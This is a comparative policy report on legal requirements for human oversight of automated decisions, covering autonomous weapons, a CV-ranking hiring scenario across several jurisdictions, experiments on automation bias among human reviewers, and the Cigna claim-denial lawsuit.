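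It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a report from 2 December, mentions no revised directive. It describes plans for a command that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin initial operations by October 2027. More autonomous weapons would then be subject to a policy whose wording may have changed.

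Congress could set firmer limits. In the summer, a Senate committee approved rules on military AI as part of the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and bar AI from planning attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. Another provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, aims to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

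### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The December 2025 working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and says states should not make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war.

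The wording leaves open when a person must exercise control. The chair of the talks asked whether someone must always oversee the selection of a target or whether control before that point can be enough, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The drone that hunts for radars would comply only if earlier control is enough. Turkey supported this looser reading in September 2026, saying that the text does not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer limits, and its working paper, ICRC (2026), proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

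The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Both countries say existing humanitarian law is enough. Supporters of a treaty reply that this law places duties on states and individuals, which leaves a gap when a machine makes the mistake.

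### Who answers when nobody intervenes

That gap is smallest for cars in Britain. Under a 2018 law, if an insured self-driving car injures a cyclist while driving itself, the insurer must pay and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The cyclist does not have to show whether the software failed or the user ignored a demand to take over. Under the 2024 Act, the government will also be able to fine the authorised company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

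An American patient has a less certain claim. If a doctor follows bad advice from exempt software, the patient can sue the doctor for negligence, because the law assumes the doctor could have checked it. If a defibrillator fails to deliver a shock, no doctor could have intervened. The patient's family might sue the manufacturer, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that passed the FDA's full approval process. The family would generally have to show that the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

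The US Department of Defense holds the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons responsible for using them with appropriate care and following the law of war. A commander who sent a drone to attack radars in an area full of civilians would have to answer for choosing that area. If the commander chose carefully but the drone misidentified an ambulance as a radar, a court would probably find no individual guilty of a war crime, because such crimes generally require intent, knowledge or recklessness. The United States could still be responsible under international law, but injured foreign civilians can rarely enforce that responsibility in American courts.

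## One hiring system under each regime

A vendor sells software that ranks CVs. An employer receives 1,000 applications for one job, and a recruiter reads the 50 that the software ranks highest. The employer rejects the other 950 applicants, 95 per cent of the total, based on the ranking alone, without anyone opening their files. The recruiter can reject a weak candidate among the 50 but will never see a strong one ranked 400th.

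The employer is a private company large enough for California's rules to apply, except in the Canadian and US federal cases, where it is a government department or agency. The answers for California and Colorado apply from 1 January 2027.

### The 950 unread applications

In the **EU**, the software is high-risk under the AI Act, but the rules for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From then on, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign competent overseers and tell applicants about the system. Until then, the main obstacle is the GDPR, which prohibits the 950 rejections unless one of its three exceptions applies. If the employer relies on contract or consent, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

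**South Korea** would probably class the software as high-impact, because nobody reviews most of the rejections. The vendor must then provide a way to intervene, regular inspections and training. The employer may have no such duties, because the draft decree treated companies that use AI in hiring as mere "users", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, however, the law firm Littler advises multinational employers to watch how enforcement develops. Under privacy law, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the automated decision or refuse it, but the right to refuse has exceptions, such as when the decision rests on consent.

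In **California**, the employer must notify applicants in advance and explain on request how the software produced its output. It need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the ranking only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the vendor has no documentation duties like Colorado's.

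In **Colorado**, the General Assembly's Act covers the ranking because it affects who gets the job. The vendor must supply documentation. The employer must give notice, explain each rejection within thirty days and, on request, provide a human review if commercially reasonable. An applicant can have a wrong graduation date corrected, but not the score itself.

The **UK** lets the employer reject the 950 automatically if it has a legal ground and offers the four safeguards, so each applicant can ask for a person to intervene. The vendor has no duties under these rules. Some of the 1,000 CVs will mention a disability or a trade union post. If the software takes this sensitive data into account, the employer will usually need the applicant's explicit consent to reject them automatically.

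A **Canadian federal department** must score the system before launch. At Level I or II the software may reject the 950 by itself, while at Level III or IV an official must make every decision. The vendor must do what its contract specifies. The applicant can challenge the rejection under the rules for public service recruitment.

A **US federal agency** would probably have to treat the ranking as high-impact, because it is a principal basis for the rejections. The agency would then have to test the system, complete an impact assessment, train operators and ensure "suitable" oversight. The vendor's obligations would again come from the contract. The applicant should get a human review where the agency considers it appropriate, but cannot enforce this under the memorandum.

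In **Singapore**, the employer chooses the level of oversight. It might rate the loss of one job opportunity as a minor harm and let the system decide without human oversight, although an applicant who has been unemployed for a year would consider the harm more serious. The framework gives the applicant no rights, and the vendor owes only what it has promised its customer.

### What the applicant can do with these rights

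Review after the decision is less useful in hiring than in lending. A bank can still grant a loan a month later, but an employer with one job may have filled it by then. Recruitment can easily end within Colorado's thirty days for the explanation or the UK's one month for a response, and neither law requires the employer to keep the job open.

Applicants can also sue under discrimination law, regardless of how much a person took part in the decision. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Penetrates the Job Market First* reports on a class action in California against Workday, a software developer, by applicants who allege that its algorithms systematically excluded older people. The court gave the case preliminary approval. In Colorado, the new Act voids contract clauses that shift liability for the vendor's or employer's own discrimination to the other. The rule does not apply to the vendor for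 uses it never intended, provided it supplied the required documentation.

One rejection can also breach several laws. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) warns of this risk for AI decisions in general. From December 2027, an EU employer that had no valid exception and assigned nobody competent to oversee the software would breach both the GDPR and the AI Act.

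The vendor could avoid some of this by removing the ranking. Colorado's Act does not cover a tool that only summarises or organises applications for human review. In the EU, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in employment is high-risk, so software that only converted CVs to a common format might also fall outside that category. But the employer bought the software to find its 50 candidates, and would then have to find them some other way.

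### South Korea's model paperwork for a hiring system

The duty guideline from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT contains a completed sample document for a fictional hiring system that reviews CVs, analyses video interviews and makes the final decision automatically. Yet the vendor's user guide is supposed to forbid customers from rejecting applicants solely on the system's output. An employer that followed that guide could not reject the 950 applications without someone reading them.

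The sample also lists when a person should step in. If the software's confidence is below 0.80, it displays a warning. If it cannot find a sentence in the application to support its assessment, it shows no evidence for it and alerts the operator. If results for men and women, or for different age groups, differ by more than a set limit, staff re-examine the whole group's results.

These checks could reveal that the software disadvantages women, a real possibility in the sample, where 65 per cent of the training data comes from men. They would not help a qualified applicant with an unusual career whom the software ranks 400th with high confidence. Under the sample's procedure, that applicant would have to object to have a human expert reconsider the result.

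### Twenty seconds or five minutes per file

In a variant of this case, the recruiter opens all 950 files, knows each applicant's rank and can move anyone onto the shortlist. The other facts stay the same. The review takes about 5.3 hours at 20 seconds per file, and about 79 hours, or two working weeks, at five minutes per file. At 240 words a minute, the recruiter can read 80 words in 20 seconds, a tenth of an 800-word CV. Five minutes is enough to read the whole CV once and spend more than a minute and a half comparing it with the job description.

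A twenty-second human review changes little in most places. It would probably be a token gesture under the GDPR, and it falls short of the analysis that California requires. In the UK the rejections would remain solely automated. In South Korea the review could even hurt applicants. It is probably too superficial to take the software out of the high-impact class, but it may be enough that the decision no longer counts as "fully automated", and the applicant would then lose the right to refuse it.

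If a recruiter has five minutes per file, understands the ranking and actually uses this authority, the rejections would probably fall outside the GDPR's prohibition, California's rules and the UK's safeguards. The 950 people would get a fairer review but lose their rights under those rules. The GDPR's prohibition might still apply if the recruiter follows the ranking almost every time, because the court in SCHUFA considered how strongly lenders relied on a score.

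The 79 hours also weaken an EU employer's case for rejecting applications unread. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that automatic sifting may be necessary for a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. Reading 20,000 CVs for five minutes each would take about 1,667 hours, most of a working year. An employer with 1,000 applications can hardly claim that reading them is impossible.

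In South Korea, the longer review would often take the software out of the high-impact class. But if one customer reviews each file for five minutes and another for 20 seconds, the same product seems to be both in and out of that class, and it is unclear from the ministry's criteria which customer's review determines the classification.

The outcome under Colorado law is also uncertain. The law firm Proskauer, in *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, advises employers to consider changes that would keep their tools from materially influencing decisions. Having a reviewer spend five minutes on each file might be enough. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a company could argue that its tool has no material influence if a person reviews every output and the relevant inputs and exercises independent judgement. Under the October draft rules, however, the employer would first have to rebut the presumption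 of material influence. Rejected applicants could not take the question to court themselves, which EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises.

A US agency could likewise argue that the ranking was no longer a principal basis for the rejections if the recruiter spent five minutes reviewing each file, though the recruiter's presence alone would not be enough.

Under the EU's AI Act, the software is high-risk and both companies keep their duties in all three versions. Canada's Directive also continues to apply. At Level III, a 20-second look might formally produce a human decision, but it would hardly satisfy the draft requirement to review the output for accuracy. In Singapore, nothing becomes compulsory in any version.

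Reading everything usually takes the employer more staff time than automating the rejections and reviewing them on request. If a proper review takes half an hour, the 79 hours needed to read everything would cover about 158 requests, or one for every six rejected applicants. Automation saves time if fewer people than that ask. In California, this employer may not have to offer a review at all, which would save even more time.

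The employer would learn more about the software by spending the 5.3 hours on about 63 randomly chosen files, at five minutes each, than by glancing at all 950. If 5 per cent of the rejected applicants were suitable, the sample would contain about three of them on average, and the employer would learn that the software was missing good people. But the UK and Californian regulators do not accept spot checks as human involvement in the decisions that nobody checked. This is reasonable, because a sample does not help the other 887 applicants.

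### The regimes compared

The table covers the main rules on individual decisions, along with two from medicine and one on vehicles. It leaves out the Council of Europe treaty, which binds states, and the technical standards and US weapons directive, which do not fit these columns well.

| Regime | Who bears the duty | Trigger | What the overseer must know | Overseer's power | When | Legal use | Binding? | Sanction |
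|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Provider and deployer | High-risk system | Capacities, limits, automation bias, meaning of output | Disregard, override, reverse, stop | During use | Duty | Yes; starts December 2027 | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover |
| EU: GDPR | Organisation that decides | Significant, solely automated decision | Enough to judge the case | Change the decision | Before, or after on request | Exemption; remedy | Yes | Up to €20m or 4% of turnover |
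| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers and suppliers of AI services | High-impact system | System's scope and performance | Intervene, halt, change operation | Design and operation | Duty; exemption if a person really decides | Act yes, guideline no | Up to 30m won for defying an order |
| California: ADMT rules | Business using the tool | Significant decision without human involvement | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Before, or after on appeal | Exemption; sometimes remedy | Yes; January 2027 | About $2,700 per violation, $8,000 if intentional |
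| California: health insurance | Insurer | Refusal, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Relevant clinical knowledge | Decide | Before | Duty | Yes | Wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
| Colorado | Deployer; developer supplies documents | Adverse decision that ADMT materially influenced | Output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | Approve, modify, override | After, on request | Remedy; exemption if the output is a minor factor | Yes; January 2027 | Civil penalties, usually after 60 days to correct |
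| UK | Organisation that decides | Significant, solely automated decision | System's logic, limits and risks (draft guidance) | Alter the decision | Before, or after on request | Exemption; remedy | Act yes, guidance no | Up to £17.5m or 4% of turnover |
| Canada | Federal department | Level III or IV | How the technology works | Make the final decision | Before | Duty | Yes, on departments | Treasury Board measures |
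| US federal government | Agency | AI as a principal basis for a significant decision | How to interpret and act on the output | Whatever is "suitable" | Agency chooses | Duty; sometimes remedy | Yes, on agencies | Agency must stop the use |
| China: privacy law | Organisation that decides | Person refuses a solely automated decision | Not specified | Not specified | After refusal | Remedy | Yes | Up to 50m yuan or 5% of turnover |
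| Brazil: AI bill | Suppliers and operators | High-risk system | Nearly the EU's list | Nearly the EU's list | During use, and after on request | Duty; remedy | Not yet law | Up to 50m reais, within 2% of turnover |
| Vietnam | Provider and deployer | High-risk system | Not specified | Intervene | During use | Duty | Yes, with transition periods | Includes compensation for damage |
| Singapore | Organisation using AI | Its own estimate of harm | The system and the subject | Depends on the approach | Depends on the approach | Advice | No | None |
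| Japan | Developers, providers and users | Risk of harm | Automation bias | Reach an independent judgement | Before decisions about people | Advice | No | None |
| Australia | Developers and deployers | Each AI system | Skills the organisation defines | Override | During use | Advice | No | None |
| US: clinical software | Developer | Advice to clinicians | Basis for the recommendation | Decide independently | Before treatment | Exemption | Yes | FDA enforcement |
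| UK: self-driving cars | Authorised company and user-in-charge | Demand to take over | How to drive | Take control | Within the set period | Duty | Yes; expected 2027 | User loses immunity; company faces regulatory action |

### Where the law reaches the vendor

Among the eight regimes in the hiring example, only South Korea, like the EU, requires the vendor to build oversight into its CV software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists South Korea's duty to ensure human supervision alongside the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, and the South Korean ministry's notice adds a way to halt the system. Colorado requires only documents from the vendor.

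The pattern is weaker when the other countries are included. Vietnam already requires high-risk systems to allow human intervention, and Brazil's bill would do the same. The difference depends more on the kind of law than on geography. The AI Act regulates a product, so it can set design requirements for the manufacturer. Privacy laws regulate the organisation that makes a decision, and even the EU's GDPR does not impose a design duty on the vendor like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act. UK vehicle law, which is also product law, requires the vehicle to respond safely if the user ignores a demand to take over.

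A Canadian government department needs software that lets its staff override a decision, so it has to ask for that feature in the contract.

Design matters in the hiring example because a recruiter can add the applicant ranked 400th to the shortlist only if the software allows changes to it. The software could also hide each applicant's rank until the recruiter has judged the CV. A stop button would halt the whole recruitment without showing which applicants the software had misjudged.

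### Which laws describe the reviewer most closely

Some US rules describe a competent reviewer in more detail than the EU does. Colorado's reviewer must look at primary evidence and may not default to the output, and California's must analyse the output together with other relevant information. California's health insurance law requires the reviewer to hold a clinical licence. The EU's AI Act requires the deployer's staff to have competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify what they must read in an individual case.

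But the AI Act is more detailed about what the overseer must understand and be able to do with the system, including recognising malfunctions and resisting automation bias. It also gives the overseer the power to stop the system, which Colorado does not. The pattern mostly does not hold outside the United States. The UK's more detailed tests are in draft guidance, and China and Vietnam specify less than the EU.

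Colorado also requires a careful review only when one of the 950 asks for it. No regime in the table sets a minimum time per file, so an employer that allows 20 seconds can't work out from the rules how much more time it needs.

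## What experiments show about human reviewers

Most of the laws compared so far assume that a trained person with enough information and authority will notice and correct a system's errors. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Reviewers catch some errors, but they also follow wrong advice they could have rejected and override correct advice.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

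In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's Directive, emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

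The power to override a system helps only if people use it in the right cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

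Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and defendants then depend on judges to notice its errors. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that it would not trust without frequent overrides.

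The rules can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the software's suppliers blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the software.

Green would first require an institution to justify using the algorithm at all. For example, a city that wanted software to select benefit claims for investigation would have to show that the use was acceptable in principle, that the software was accurate, fair and transparent, and that the decision did not need too much individual judgement. If caseworkers were to oversee the software, the city would have to test whether they could do so, usually with lay volunteers first and then with practitioners.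 The public or an elected body would have to approve the city's published report before launch, and the city would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

This would cost more than appointing a reviewer, but it would put the burden of proof on the institution that chose the system. Canada's impact assessment, by contrast, does not require testing the reviewers.

### Replies in defence of oversight

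Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They attribute much of the problem to poor design, unclear roles and lack of time, all of which organisations can change. They also set different standards for different tasks, so an overseer who only takes over when a system breaks down need not outperform it at its ordinary work.

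This position is closer to Green's than it first appears, because the two define "human oversight" differently. Green means a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision, while Gaube and colleagues include people who study results over weeks and retrain the system. Green's proposal also requires long-term monitoring. They still disagree, mainly about whether case-by-case review should count as a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works.

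A legal reply is that ineffective review does not satisfy the EU's rule. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to be "effectively overseen", which takes more than a person's presence. But a regulator may struggle to prove a breach. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the correct answer is often unknown, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer relied on the system too much. They also criticise the Act for placing the duty on providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although deployers control workload and other working conditions, which also contribute to the bias.

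Others argue that accuracy is not the only reason to involve people. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe many roles a person may play and want regulators to decide which one they need. *Better together* links human oversight to accountability and empathy. Someone who has lost a benefit may value a conversation with an official even if the official is no more accurate than the software. Most experiments do not measure the value of such conversations, so they cannot refute this argument, but an official has to open the file to provide either accuracy or empathy.

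Walter (2023) takes a middle position, recommending human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green cites one such case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose between the two in each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals'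 pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the professionals to work without AI, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to favour men. Neither system eliminated discrimination by nationality.

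The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when its overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, they chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

Frequent disagreement with a system is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, though regulators and courts tend to look for it. In SCHUFA, for example, the Court of Justice asked how strongly lenders relied on a score. The professionals in this experiment would have looked independent by that measure, yet the AI's bias still affected whom they chose. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance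 on when to override the AI.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

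Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than twice the five minutes per CV in the hiring comparison, and were free to ignore the advice. Flawed advice lowered their scores even though they had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

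Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, even though they could all see the image. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

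Seeing what happens to patients may not help reviewers correct a wrong label either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 doctors a series of 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw the result. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

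Participants treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others, a large effect (Cohen's d of 0.91). They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Their own choices helped to hide the error, because at those treatment rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 14 of the others, which seems to confirm the label. A lender faces a similar problem, since it never learns whether the people its software rejected would have repaid.

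Results from real clinics can be more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who did not. This suggests the doctors were not copying its content. But the analysis compared only the notes' characteristics and did not measure how well doctors caught errors.

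### What helps reviewers notice errors

Warning people about AI errors makes them somewhat less likely to follow those errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue by colour with the help of a biased AI. In the first, with 175 students, telling participants that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time reduced their tendency to follow its errors more than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, however, people who had the AI and a warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

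A warning about the particular case may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

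The trial did not test the two cues separately, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models noticing the error. If they all miss it, a green light could make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Colorado's August draft rules might not allow such an aid in a human review, because they would bar the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology.

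Asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the output can also improve results, according to studies that Green cites. Japan's voluntary guidelines recommend something similar.

The evidence on whether explanations help human reviewers is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors identify and correct a model's errors. But a meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cite found no significant effect of explanations on the joint performance of people and AI. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These findings matter for the US exemption for clinical software, which assumes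 that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can review it independently.

### How the findings match the legal elements

| Legal element | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | EU AI Act, Colorado, UK draft guidance | Limited support: earlier research found that it reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it |
| Authority to override | EU, California, Colorado, UK draft guidance | Not enough alone: judges and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study often used it badly |
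| Access to primary evidence | Colorado; in part California | Not enough alone: radiologists followed wrong ratings with the image in view |
| Awareness of automation bias | EU AI Act | Mixed: warnings about errors helped in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but professionals warned of discrimination still followed the AI |
| Two-person checks | EU AI Act, for remote biometric identification | None of these experiments tested them |
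| Enough time | California regulator's reply to comments | None of these experiments varied time or workload |

The experiments show that reviewers who have authority and the original evidence still miss errors. Both remain useful, because a reviewer without authority cannot correct anything, and one without the evidence may have no way to discover an error. But a law that requires only these two things does not ensure good review.

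*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a second overseer per case among its questions for checking compliance with the AI Act. The benefit depends on how independent the two people are. If two officers would each confirm a false facial recognition match in 40 cases out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would confirm it in 16. If the same convincing image misleads them both, the figure could be close to 40. The AI Act's requirement that the two verify a match separately is therefore important.

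### The claims against Cigna

A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors' review of payment requests was only nominal. The company uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), in which software compares treatments with preset criteria. According to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the software let Cigna's doctors refuse payment in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. The complaint alleges that they refused more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

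At that speed, doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per request. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a further claim that one medical director rejected 60,000 requests in one month.

These figures come from a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which cited internal documents and interviewed former Cigna officials. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The company said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

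In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed, as NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports. That ruling did not establish that the allegations are true, and no court has yet decided the case. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, confirms that PxDx exists and that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It also shows that the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class and that the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

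The legal dispute is about whether Cigna's process met a California requirement to review each case individually. It concerns refusals made before SB 1120, the state's law on AI in health insurance, took effect in 2025. Even if the court accepts the figure of 1.2 seconds, that would only show how little the doctors reviewed. Someone would have to check the case files to find out how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.
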